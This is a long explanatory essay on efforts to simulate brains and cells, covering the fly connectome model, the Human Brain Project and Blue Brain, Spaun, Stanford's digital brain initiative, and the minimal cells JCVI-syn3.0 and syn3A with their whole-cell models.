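Some of the successful predictions were new. Biologists had thought that taste neurons labelled Ir94e might attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. In real flies, activating the neurons did make them less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but did not stop them from responding to one twenty times as concentrated.

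The model also did well on grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers antennal grooming. The first group has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the second has 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings confirmed this, although one would expect both to activate it from the synapse counts alone. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the simulation removed the effect, though the researchers had not yet tried this in a fly.

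Most of the model's failures were predictable from its assumptions. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted no effect. Phantom probably inhibits another inhibitory neuron and so releases the feeding circuit from inhibition. In the model that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a neuron that flies need for a normal response to sugar. Disrupting a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the neuron, which suggests that Usnea relies on signals the model leaves out.

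### Why the fly did better than the worm

The fly models passed easier tests than the worm models faced. Randi and colleagues tested whether their model could predict how strongly neurons throughout the worm's head would respond, while Shiu's team mostly tested yes-or-no predictions about two well-understood circuits with known sensory neurons and outputs. A model can correctly predict whether a motor neuron will fire but get its firing rate badly wrong, and Shiu and colleagues say their model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

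They cite the worm results as a warning that their model will do badly on circuits that depend heavily on signals outside the synapses. Nobody has yet measured responses across the whole fly brain as thoroughly as in the worm's head.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests why studying one circuit at a time might work. It models the fly's brain as many small, largely independent groups of neurons, so stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. If real brains behave like this, errors elsewhere in the map will matter little to someone studying feeding. The paper says that only further experiments can show how well signals travel across the whole brain.

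### What would count as an emulated fly

Shiu's model is an obvious starting point for a company that wants to build a digital fly. The paper lists Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, as one author's present address. But the published model is still far from a complete fly.

*Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a supporter of brain emulation, suggests a reasonable minimum for an emulation: the wiring, hormones and other modulatory systems, relevant cells other than neurons, accurate activity, and changes in the wiring as the animal learns. The essay says no existing model has all of these. Shiu's model has the wiring and a rough version of the activity.

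The essay describes the model's firing rates and rhythms as in line with those of real flies, a more favorable assessment than Shiu and colleagues give.

A video of a virtual fly walking would not be enough to show that someone had emulated its brain. The FlyWire map does not contain the leg circuits in the nerve cord, so a walking fly based on that map alone would need a substitute for them. A programmer could write a good walking controller and have the simulated brain determine only when the fly starts, stops and turns. The company would have to disclose which parts came from the connectome, and whether the fly still behaved properly after someone shuffled the connections, as Shiu's team did. The evidence would be stronger if the company also predicted the effects of silencing particular neurons and an independent laboratory checked the predictions in real flies.

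### From a cubic millimetre to a whole mouse

The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Its researchers first recorded neural activity in this tissue while the mouse watched videos. They found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close their fibres run. This "like-to-like" rule helps predict connections on average, but it can't explain why a particular neuron responds as it does. Many of the mapped neurons' inputs also come from outside the cubic millimetre.

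*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* notes that modellers have used the activity and wiring of nearly 12,000 neurons from this dataset to set up artificial networks. These did better on decision-making tasks than networks without such constraints. The result is useful to engineers, but it doesn't test whether the wiring predicts the activity of the mouse's own neurons, as Lappalainen's team did for the fly.

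A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's. Asimov Press reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, estimated the money and time needed to map a mouse brain. Imaging the brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and use 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Checking the software's tracing by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

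The essay now estimates that about five years and $100 million would be enough, less than a seventieth of the earlier cost estimate. It gives three reasons. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so they can use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, has developed protein barcodes that give neurons distinct colours, so tracers are less likely to confuse them. Google's PATHFINDER software speeds up the checking to about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

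The new estimate looks optimistic even with these improvements. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so at PATHFINDER's speed the checking would take more than 7 million hours. If a person had to be present throughout, wages at $20 an hour would total about $150 million, not including the cost of microscopes. For the estimate to hold, the barcodes or better software would have to reduce the human work further. That may well happen, since checking was by far the largest cost in the 2023 estimate and is the part software is improving fastest.

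The essay's $100 million is for the map, and researchers would still need recordings to find the properties that the wiring does not show. The 12,000 neurons from MICrONS are less than 0.02 percent of a mouse's brain. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory suggests that a small sample could be enough if the brain's activity has few dimensions. But the activity may have many dimensions when a mouse is running, smelling food and remembering where it found some yesterday, so a small sample might not be enough.

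## The Human Brain Project and the difference between simulating and understanding

The fly brain simulation started from a finished wiring diagram. The Human Brain Project proposed to simulate the human brain, which nobody had mapped and which has about 600,000 times as many neurons. Henry Markram, the project's founder, had promised a cell-level simulation within a decade.

The project received €607 million of the promised €1 billion. According to Scientific American, Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, doubts that anyone would have funded it without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

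The grant proposal's stated aim was more cautious than Markram's claims. The aim was to build computing infrastructure for a worldwide collaboration and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", as quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review for the European Commission. It set no deadline, and a machine could emulate those capabilities without copying the brain's cells.

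### The open letter and the change of aims

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the project's cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and attention. A network of 18 laboratories left the project. That July, scientists said in an open letter to the European Commission that the project was badly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. Scientific American reported more than 150 signatories, while Pipa and colleagues put the number at several hundred.

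The project's board began mediation in September 2014, with a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. In February 2015 the board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger one. The mediators reported in March 2015 (Pipa and colleagues give the year as 2014, before the mediation had begun). They told the project to set concrete objectives that it could reach in the time available, concentrate on fewer activities, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and describe its aims "clearly and faithfully".

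Pipa and colleagues say the project followed all of this advice. It put more of its effort into shared tools, and in 2016 it launched six computing platforms for work such as simulation and robotics. The platforms were largely separate at first, but the project later joined them into EBRAINS, which also offers an atlas with maps of about 200 brain regions. EBRAINS had about 8,500 returning users when the project ended, and in January 2024 the Commission granted another €38 million to develop it.

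### Simulating a piece of rat cortex

Markram had already been trying his method on a much smaller scale at the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's cortex, in the area that handles touch in the hind limb. The simulated piece contains about 31,000 neurons.

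The researchers recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain. The shapes of 2,052 were clear enough to classify, and the researchers made digital copies of 1,009. They sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape, then into 207 by shape and electrical behaviour. To get to 31,000 neurons, they copied each of the 1,009 many times with small random variations, and placed the copies at the densities they had estimated for each layer of the cortex.

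The researchers had no wiring diagram, so they used rules to predict one. Their program searched for places where one simulated neuron's axon came close to another's dendrite (a branch that receives signals). Real axons pass many dendrites without connecting to them, so the program kept only enough of these contacts to match measurements of how densely synapses occur along an axon and how many synapses two connected neurons usually share. This produced about 8 million connections with 37 million synapses, or between four and five per connection.

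Finally, the researchers gave each type of neuron and synapse its own electrical properties, added input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, and ran the simulation. They report that it reproduced a range of earlier experiments "without parameter tuning", meaning that they fitted the properties of individual cells to recordings but did not then adjust them to make the whole network behave correctly. The match with earlier experiments therefore suggests that the models of the individual parts were close to correct.

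The simulated neurons also switched sharply between firing together in waves and firing more independently, a behavior that nobody had built into the model. Markram and colleagues suggest that real cortex may operate near this switching point and use it to process information in different ways.

That is an interesting hypothesis, but the simulated tissue had no body and no task. It could show that a network like this can switch between two kinds of activity, but not what a rat uses the switch for. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part in the Human Brain Project, similarly complained that the project as a whole had produced clever applications but little that connected the different scales of the brain.

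### What a larger model revealed about the first

In January 2026 the Blue Brain researchers published a model about 140 times larger than the 2015 one. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, still based on only 1,017 digitally copied cells. Each copied cell was the template for about 4,000 simulated ones, compared with about 30 in 2015.

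Many of the synapses on these neurons would normally receive signals from brain regions outside the model, so the researchers replaced that input with random noise. Nine adjustable numbers set the strength of the noise for different groups of neurons, and a tenth controlled its pattern. Ten is very few for a model of this size, which makes it harder to get the right answer just by adjusting them. The researchers recreated five laboratory experiments, but they used two to calibrate the model, so only the other three are independent tests.

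Isbister and colleagues say the new model behaves more realistically than the 2015 version but still differs from living tissue. One problem is the rule for predicting connections. If an inhibitory neuron's axon passes equally close to an excitatory neuron and another inhibitory neuron, the rule treats them as equally likely partners. But electron microscope images from the MICrONS project show that some inhibitory neurons connect mainly to other inhibitory neurons. This can reverse their effect, because inhibiting an inhibitory neuron frees the cells it was suppressing.

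The researchers built a second version of the wiring that followed these preferences. Its inhibitory neurons received more inhibition and needed more outside input to fire at realistic rates. Excitatory neurons near the surface of the cortex responded more strongly to stimulation, while deeper ones responded more weakly. The original rules had produced a plausible network with the wrong connections, and researchers needed a real wiring diagram to discover the error.

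### Spaun

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo took nearly the opposite approach with Spaun, a simulated brain published in 2012. They began with eight tasks and designed a brain that could do them. Spaun takes in images of digits and symbols and draws its answers with a simulated arm. If it is shown an instruction to count up three from four, for example, it draws a 7. It can also remember lists and complete simple patterns.

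Spaun has about 2.5 million neurons, far more than the 2015 Blue Brain model, but its neurons are much simpler. The designers decided what each group of neurons should represent and what each set of connections should compute, then calculated connection strengths that would perform those computations. They can therefore explain in a few sentences how Spaun counts, without listing its neurons.

Spaun's designers can explain how it counts because they chose the method themselves. A brain might count in some other way and give the same answers. Spaun tends to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, as people do, which is modest evidence that its memory resembles ours, but other designs could make the same mistakes. Blue Brain's neurons are much closer to real ones than Spaun's, but its designers have much less idea of what those neurons are for.

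### Two verdicts on the project

Pipa and colleagues conclude that the Human Brain Project made "an important and influential contribution" to understanding the brain. They credit it with more than 3,000 publications, 12 new companies, and advances in computer chips modelled on neurons. It exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. The targets they single out measure how many institutions used EBRAINS, a shared platform, or contributed to it. That is a sensible way to judge a shared platform, but it does not show how well any model predicts a brain.

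Pipa and colleagues are also too generous about the project's most promising medical work. Researchers built models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to help surgeons find where seizures begin, and started a trial, EPINOV, that recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals. Pipa and colleagues describe the approach as "validated" by this trial, then say in the next sentence that its results are still to come.

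The critics whom Scientific American interviewed judged the project by what they had learned from it about the brain. Frégnac said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who signed the open letter and left the project, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. David Hansel, a neuroscientist who was never part of it, said the project had no list of reasonable questions to answer.

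These verdicts mostly concern different goals. The project built the infrastructure it proposed, which thousands of people use, but not Markram's simulation. Even Pipa and colleagues write that linking the smallest scales of the brain to behaviour "is still in its early phase". John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative in the United States, defends collecting data without a hypothesis when it is unclear how to reach a major goal. That is a good defence of the atlas and the platform, but not of the original promise, which assumed that Markram already knew how to build the simulation.

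### Why there was no simulated brain

There is plenty of evidence of bad management, including the departure of 18 laboratories, the open letter, the removal of the executive committee, and further leadership changes between 2016 and 2020. The project lost time and goodwill as a result. But Blue Brain, a separate project, kept working on Markram's method after the Human Brain Project had changed direction, and its 2026 model has about 0.005 percent as many neurons as a human brain. The quarrels in the larger consortium can't explain most of that gap.

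Missing data were a bigger obstacle than limited computing power. More computing power would have let the project simulate more neurons, but researchers would still not have known how those neurons connect. Isbister and colleagues modelled one of the best-studied pieces of cortex in any animal, and they still had to use mouse measurements where rat data were missing, adult rat measurements where data from young rats were missing, and measurements from two parts of the touch area to represent the rest. Scientists know less about living human neurons because they have far fewer chances to record from them.

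Supporters of simulation reply that they don't need to measure everything. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, which Markram co-wrote, presents simulation as a way to fill gaps in the data. Markram and colleagues also argue that measurements constrain one another, so a well-chosen sample can be enough, and they got surprisingly far with 1,009 cells. But predictions about missing data still have to be checked, and the preferences of the inhibitory neurons show how a reasonable guess can be wrong.

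The evidence that the concept was mistaken is less direct, because nobody has had an accurate simulation of a human brain, so nobody could test whether one would lead to understanding. It includes Hansel's complaint and the mediators' advice to set concrete objectives, which suggests that the project lacked them. Markram also did not specify how closely the simulation had to match a brain, or on which measurements, so people could have disagreed about whether he had succeeded even if he had simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer.

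### If the simulation were exact

Suppose someone built a perfect simulation of one woman's brain and body. If she reached for a cup, the simulated woman would reach for it too, and a scientist could look up the voltage of every neuron during the movement. To find out whether she would still reach for the cup if it were steaming, the scientist could run the simulation again with a steaming cup.

The scientist still couldn't tell from the voltages which neurons estimated the distance to the cup, which planned the movement, or whether the brain divides the work that way. The simulation also wouldn't show which details were specific to this woman and which apply to everyone. Jonas and Kording were in much the same position with their simulated microprocessor, as are interpretability researchers whenever they run a trained network.

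An exact simulation would still make the search for answers much easier. A brain is never in quite the same state twice, so an experimenter who silences a neuron has to repeat the test many times to separate the effect of silencing it from chance. In a simulation, the experimenter can run the same second twice, with the same starting state and random events, and change only that neuron, so any difference between the runs comes from the change. Experimenters can also make changes that are impossible in an animal. For example, Isbister and colleagues rewired the inhibitory neurons throughout their model and kept the rest the same.

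Even a fast simulation would leave too many combinations of neurons to test, as in the worm. If one run took a minute, a computer could silence each of 31,000 neurons in turn in about three weeks, but testing every pair would take more than 900 years. The scientist would need some idea of which neurons to test together.

Scientists could turn the simulation into an explanation by simplifying it until it stopped working. For example, they could replace thousands of detailed neurons with a single number for their average activity. If the simulated woman still picked up the cup, the details of those neurons would not matter for that action. Pipa and colleagues note that models of whole populations of neurons need far less computing power, but have to keep some biological details, such as receptor types, to reproduce different states of the brain. An exact simulation would let scientists test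 which details to keep.

*A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* cites Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of a nerve cell's electrical spike as evidence for simulation. They simulated the spike more than 60 years before the paper appeared, and their model predicted properties of ion-channel gates long before anyone observed them. But The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* cites the same model as an example of a good theory, because it reduces the spike to four variables. People can hold four variables in their heads and work out what happens when one changes. Hodgkin and Huxley's success is strong evidence for simulating a mechanism that someone has already simplified, but much weaker evidence for simulating millions of detailed neurons in the hope that a simple account will emerge.

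The same essay asks whether understanding would still matter if accurate predictions led to better treatments. Real models are only approximately right, so doctors need some way to tell which patients a model's predictions will be wrong for, and knowing why the model works would help. An exact simulation would not have this problem, because it would by definition be right about every patient it copied. A patient with epilepsy might reasonably not care why a model works, as long as the surgeon removed the right piece of tissue.

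### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In 2025 researchers used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, to simulate a mouse cortex. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* says scientists can use the model to study how seizures spread or how brain waves support attention, and to test many ideas that they once had to test one at a time in living tissue.

Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, said the work shows that such simulations run effectively "with enough computing power". This computing achievement removes one common objection to simulating large brains, but it does not show that a seizure in the model would spread as it does in a mouse. To test that, researchers would have to predict a seizure's path with the model and then compare the prediction with a recording of a real seizure.

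Arkhipov's institute is optimistic. Its article *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (Muir, 2026) says scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that emulating a human brain might happen in our lifetime. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, who led a recent review of the field, puts more emphasis on measurement. According to the university's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, the review argues that a copy's quality depends fundamentally on how much of the living brain scientists can measure, check and keep up to date. Electron microscopes generally need preserved tissue, so they can't track a living person's changing connections.

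### Stanford's digital brain

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a plan to make a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that private donors are funding the project, that Stanford would not disclose the amount, and that questions remain about its feasibility and scientific usefulness. The researchers intend to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reports that on 11 November they were still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

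Markram wanted to build a brain from simulated cells. The Stanford team will instead train an artificial neural network to predict brain activity, much as developers train a language model to predict text. The team will record brain activity with two kinds of scanner. One tracks blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimetre but is slow. The other measures the magnetic fields of active neurons to within a millisecond but locates those neurons poorly. In the first experiments, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember parts of them, and describe what they saw and heard.

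Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the project's own account, predicts that a model that matches both kinds of scan and the person's behaviour will show brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, perhaps in as much detail as recordings from inside the skull.

That seems optimistic. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells. If a thousand of them respond to faces and another thousand respond equally strongly to houses, seeing either would increase the blood flow by the same amount. If the person says "house", the model has to represent the difference somewhere, but neither the scan nor the answer shows which cells represent it. Even the fly models, which had the real wiring, sometimes learned to detect motion with some of their neurons having the wrong preferences.

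The Stanford team plans to test its model on conditions absent from its training data, on other groups' data, and against simpler models. Recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons would be a good test of the bold prediction. The word "twin" is harder to defend, because Zhang uses it for a model of one particular person that changes with new measurements of that person, and a network trained on 100 people is not yet a twin of any of them.

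Daniel Yamins, one of the project's scientists, wants to use the model to find out where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. A black-box model could do this if its predictions were reliable. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes a smaller network that already exists, which predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images, and compares it to a flight simulator in which scientists could practise experiments.

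Neuroscientists dispute whether such models will also explain the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on a published exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about this question and about whether an explanation would require a model of the body. Meta and Neuralink are among the others that have released or started building such models this year, according to the same article. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts these models with Newton's laws, which its author could use to explain to a nephew why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms. The author doesn't know whether anyone will find a comparably short description of how a brain model's features produce behaviour.

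Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, puts it more bluntly in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). "You can't explain one black box with another black box," she says. She has a point, but an artificial network is much easier to examine than a brain, and some scientists have already begun. *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?* analyses how the internal units of a network that predicts neural activity from videos represent those videos, as a step toward making the network interpretable. Even if this succeeds, it will explain only the network, and researchers will still need animal experiments to find out whether the brain works the same way.

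## Minimal cells: genes that are essential and still unexplained

The Human Brain Project had to guess at most of the parts it wanted to simulate. The minimal cell JCVI-syn3.0, by contrast, has only 473 genes, and its makers know its full DNA sequence because they synthesised the genome from chemicals. Yet when Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) reported the cell in 2016, they didn't know the specific functions of 149 of those genes.

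### Designing a genome that works

The researchers started from a synthetic genome, syn1.0, which had 901 genes. To find out which ones a cell could lose, they used transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves at random places and usually disable any gene they land in. If a cell survives with a gene disabled, that gene looks dispensable.

Hutchison and colleagues used about 16,000 insertions and the published literature to choose 440 genes to delete. They built the reduced genome in eight segments and tested each one with the rest of the genome left intact. Only one of the eight segments produced living cells, and those grew poorly. The failed design had 471 genes, almost exactly as many as the one that eventually worked, so the researchers' mistake was in which genes they chose.

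The researchers had checked only whether cells survived a disruption, not how well they grew. In the next round they pooled about 80,000 colonies, recorded where the insertions were, let the cells compete for more than 40 generations, and recorded the insertions again. Suppose losing a gene makes a cell take 10 percent longer to divide. While its competitors divide 40 times, it divides about 36 times, so its descendants' share of the population falls to about a twelfth of what it was at the start. Insertions in that gene will be common at the start and rare at the end. The researchers called such genes quasi-essential, because a cell can live without them but grows more slowly.

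The researchers initially classified 240 genes as essential, 229 as quasi-essential and 432 as nonessential. After three more cycles of designing, building and testing, they produced syn3.0, which takes about three hours to double, compared with one hour for the natural bacterium. Keeping more of the quasi-essential genes would have made syn3.0 grow faster but enlarged its genome, so the genome's size partly reflects how slow a growth rate the researchers would accept.

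None of these steps requires knowing what a gene does, so the team could build a working cell without being able to explain almost a third of its genes.

### Why removing one gene at a time misleads

Suppose genes A and B each produce an enzyme that makes the same indispensable ingredient. The cell needs one of them but not both.

| Gene A | Gene B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Cell grows |
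| Removed | Present | Cell grows |
| Present | Removed | Cell grows |
| Removed | Removed | Cell dies |

Disrupting one gene at a time tests only the first three rows. A researcher who relies on this method will label both genes nonessential, design a genome without either, and get a dead cell. Progress Educational Trust's *World's simplest synthetic cell reveals gaps in genetic knowledge* reports that Craig Venter, the institute's founder, compared this to removing one engine from a jet aeroplane that can still fly without it. Removing the second engine shows that the plane needs at least one.

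Real bacteria have many such pairs. *Bacterial genome reductions* describes an early attempt to shrink the genome of *E. coli*, in which the cell could survive losing either gene in certain pairs but died when both were deleted. *Minimization of the Bacillus subtilis divisome suggests FtsZ and SepF can form* (Celik Gulsoy, Saaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that *B. subtilis* has about a dozen conserved proteins that support cell division. Most can be removed individually, but removing more than one is often lethal.

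Testing every pair of the 432 nonessential genes in syn1.0 would have required 93,096 double deletions, and would still have missed any job shared by three genes. Hutchison and colleagues saved work by repeating the disruption experiment after each cycle on the smallest genome that still supported good growth. If genes A and B share an essential job and B has already been deleted, disrupting A kills the cell, so A now shows up as essential.

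If they had deleted A first, B would have become the essential gene. The cell therefore has two possible minimal genomes, one with A and one with B. Ten independent pairs like this would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally small genomes. Whether a gene is essential depends on which other genes the cell has, so syn3.0 is one of many minimal versions of its parent.

A gene can also look more essential than it is. Some bacteria carry a gene for a toxin next to a gene for its antidote. Deleting the antidote gene kills the cell, but the cell may need that gene only because of the toxin. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides, encodes an assortment* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be such a pair in syn3.0's parent. The designers had deleted the toxin gene and kept the antidote gene, which should then have been useless. But cells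 that lost the antidote gene in a later round of disruptions still grew less well, and Mushegian and colleagues suspect that it has a second function.

An insertion can also disturb neighbouring genes, which makes the disrupted gene look more important than it is. Self-repair in neural networks misleads researchers in the same way as paired genes, because other parts compensate for the one removed and make it look less important than it is.

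### Seven genes for dividing normally

Syn3.0 survives, but its cells often grow into long filaments or form small bubbles. To correct this, the JCVI researchers restored 19 of the genes they had removed and took out two others. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports that the resulting strain, syn3A, has 493 genes, forms regular spheres and doubles in about two hours.

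In 2021 researchers reported that normal division required seven of the 19 restored genes. Biologists already knew that two of the seven, *ftsZ* and *sepF*, help cells divide. FtsZ proteins form a ring around the middle of the cell, where it will divide. A third gene produces an enzyme that breaks down an unidentified molecule. The other four produce proteins of unknown function that probably attach to the membrane.

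This result favors studying a system by shrinking it, because seven genes are few enough to investigate one by one. But five of the seven had no clear role, and which genes are on the list depends on the rest of the genome. Deleting *ftsZ*, *sepF* and the enzyme's gene from syn3A does not produce the extreme variety of shapes seen in syn3.0.

### How the number of unexplained genes has fallen

Several published counts of the unexplained genes are in circulation, and they don't all measure the same thing.

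| Year | Cell | Unexplained genes | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | syn3.0 | 149 of 473 | Genes without a specific known function |
| 2016 | syn3.0 | About 65 of 438 | Protein-coding genes with no known function at all |
| 2019 | syn3A | 91 of 452 | Protein-coding genes of unclear function |
| 2026 | syn3.0 | 40 of 438 | Protein-coding genes without even a predicted function |

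The two counts for 2016 differ by 84 genes, which biologists could describe only in general terms. They might know, for example, what class of reaction a protein catalyses but not which molecules it acts on. The last count leaves out genes with a vague or untested description, so it would be misleading to say that the number has fallen from 149 to 40. A fairer comparison is from about 65 to 40.

Not all of the 149 genes were strictly essential. Breuer and colleagues note that the designers kept a few apparently nonessential genes because that made the genome easier to build. When Breuer's group repeated the disruption experiment on syn3A, they found 30 essential genes whose function was unclear.

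Shrinking the genome made the problem more manageable. By Breuer and colleagues' count, 20 percent of syn3A's protein-coding genes have an unclear function, compared with 38 percent in *E. coli* and 45 percent in *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*. That is 91 genes in syn3A and 1,780 in *E. coli*, one of the most thoroughly studied organisms in biology.

Most of the progress has come from using computers to compare unknown proteins with ones already studied, because proteins with similar sequences or shapes often do similar jobs. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life’s Mechanism* reports that such methods suggested functions for 66 of the original 149, including 24 possible transporters, which carry molecules across the cell's membrane.

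Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, asked what functions an engineer would expect a living cell to need, then looked for genes that might provide them, much like searching a chip for adders. Later work with a similar approach drew attention to functions that biologists had overlooked, such as disposing of damaged proteins and neutralising toxic by-products of metabolism.

Mushegian and colleagues examined the 56 proteins that remained after this first round of predictions and found informative resemblances for 16. They found more than half of these by comparing sequences alone. For the rest, they had to compare shapes predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system, with known structures in the Protein Data Bank.

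Three predictions for one of the 16 all make it a transporter but differ on what it carries. It looks like a sugar transporter, which would fit because syn3.0 has genes for processing certain sugars but no known way to bring them into the cell. Mushegian and colleagues say it might instead transport the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and a rival computer method identifies it as a vitamin transporter.

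Resemblance is even less helpful when the protein's function has changed. At least five of the 16 look like enzymes that have lost the parts they need to work. One of them is related to a bacterial toxin and is essential to the cell, although it seems unable to carry out the toxin's reaction. Knowing what its relatives do doesn't explain why the cell dies without it. Mushegian and colleagues say that determining what all these proteins do will require further experiments.

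### Simulating a whole cell

Biologists began to simulate entire cells before they had explained all the genes. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) describes a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a human parasite with 525 genes. The model divides the cell's workings into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and uses the mathematics suited to each.

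Each step starts from the current state of the cell, including how many molecules of each kind it contains. The program runs the 28 submodels separately for one second of simulated time, combines their effects into a new state, and repeats this until the cell divides. The method assumes that the processes represented by the submodels have little effect on one another within one second.

The model uses more than 1,900 measured values from over 900 publications. Some of these values conflicted. For example, the published amount of DNA per cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of the cell's one chromosome. After resolving these conflicts, Karr and colleagues checked that the model reproduced the doubling time and chemical composition in the data they had used to build it. They then compared its predictions with data they had not used, including a large set of small-molecule concentrations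 measured in *E. coli* rather than in the modeled species. In that set, 70 percent of the predicted concentrations were within a factor of ten of the measured ones, which is a loose standard.

The model also produced an explanation that biologists can understand without the simulation and test in living cells. The time simulated cells took to start copying their DNA varied by 64 percent, and the time they spent copying it varied by 38 percent, but the length of the whole cell cycle varied by only 9 percent. Karr and colleagues traced this smaller variation to the supply of DNA building blocks. A cell that starts copying late has had longer to stockpile them, so it copies its DNA faster and makes up some of the lost time.

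The model was less successful at predicting which genes the cell needs. Karr and colleagues disabled each of the 525 genes in turn, in more than 3,000 simulations, and found that 284 were essential in the model. Breuer and colleagues cite laboratory experiments suggesting that 382 of the protein-coding genes are essential. By that count, the model missed at least 98 essential genes, even if all 284 of its predictions were correct.

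Genes without known functions help explain the shortfall. The model covers every gene with an annotated function, but the gene counts for its 28 submodels add up to only 410, so at least 115 genes play no part in any simulated process. Disabling one of these genes can't harm the simulated cell, even if the real cell needs it.

It is also hard to call the model a short description of the cell. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* reports that the model's code fills nearly 3,000 pages. The bacterium's genome would fill fewer than 200 pages at 3,000 letters per page, though a cell contains much more than its genome.

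### From metabolism to a dividing cell

Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has spent years building a model of syn3A with researchers at JCVI, starting with its metabolism. Breuer and colleagues assembled a network of 338 chemical reactions involving 155 genes, then removed each gene from the model to see whether the simulated cell could still grow. Every gene the simulated cell needed was also essential or quasi-essential in the laboratory. But the living cell needed 92 percent of the 155 genes and the simulated cell only 79 percent, a difference of about 20 genes. Those genes all have at least a proposed role in metabolism, so the missing knowledge isn't confined to genes of unknown function.

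Thornburg, Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*, added the processes that copy DNA and turn genes into proteins, using measured quantities of syn3A's proteins and reaction speeds from the literature. A 2022 model combined these parts, and its developers proposed using it to predict the effects of changes such as adding a new chemical pathway. In its announcement, JCVI called the model the most complete whole-cell simulation to date and reported that 92 of syn3A's 493 genes had unknown functions.

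The group first simulated a complete cell cycle in three dimensions in a 2025 preprint. The published version, *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026), describes a simulated cell that takes in nutrients, copies its chromosome, grows and splits in two. A full cycle of 105 minutes takes six days to compute, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. On average, the simulated cells divided within two minutes of the time real cells take.

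That is a remarkable technical achievement, but the two-minute agreement is only partly a prediction, because the researchers used fluorescence images of real cells to constrain how the simulated ones grew and repeatedly refined the simulations against experiments. They also report that the model reproduced how long RNA molecules last and how many ribosomes (protein-making machines) the cell contains. Such results are stronger evidence when the same measurements were not used to adjust the model.

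Some of the inputs also come from other species. The follow-up study *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* sets the simulated cell's DNA copying speed at 100 letters a second, based on measurements in a related bacterium. Two copying machines working in opposite directions at that speed need about 45 minutes to copy syn3A's 543,000 letters. The study's 45-minute copying time therefore mostly confirms that the speed fits the rest of the timetable.

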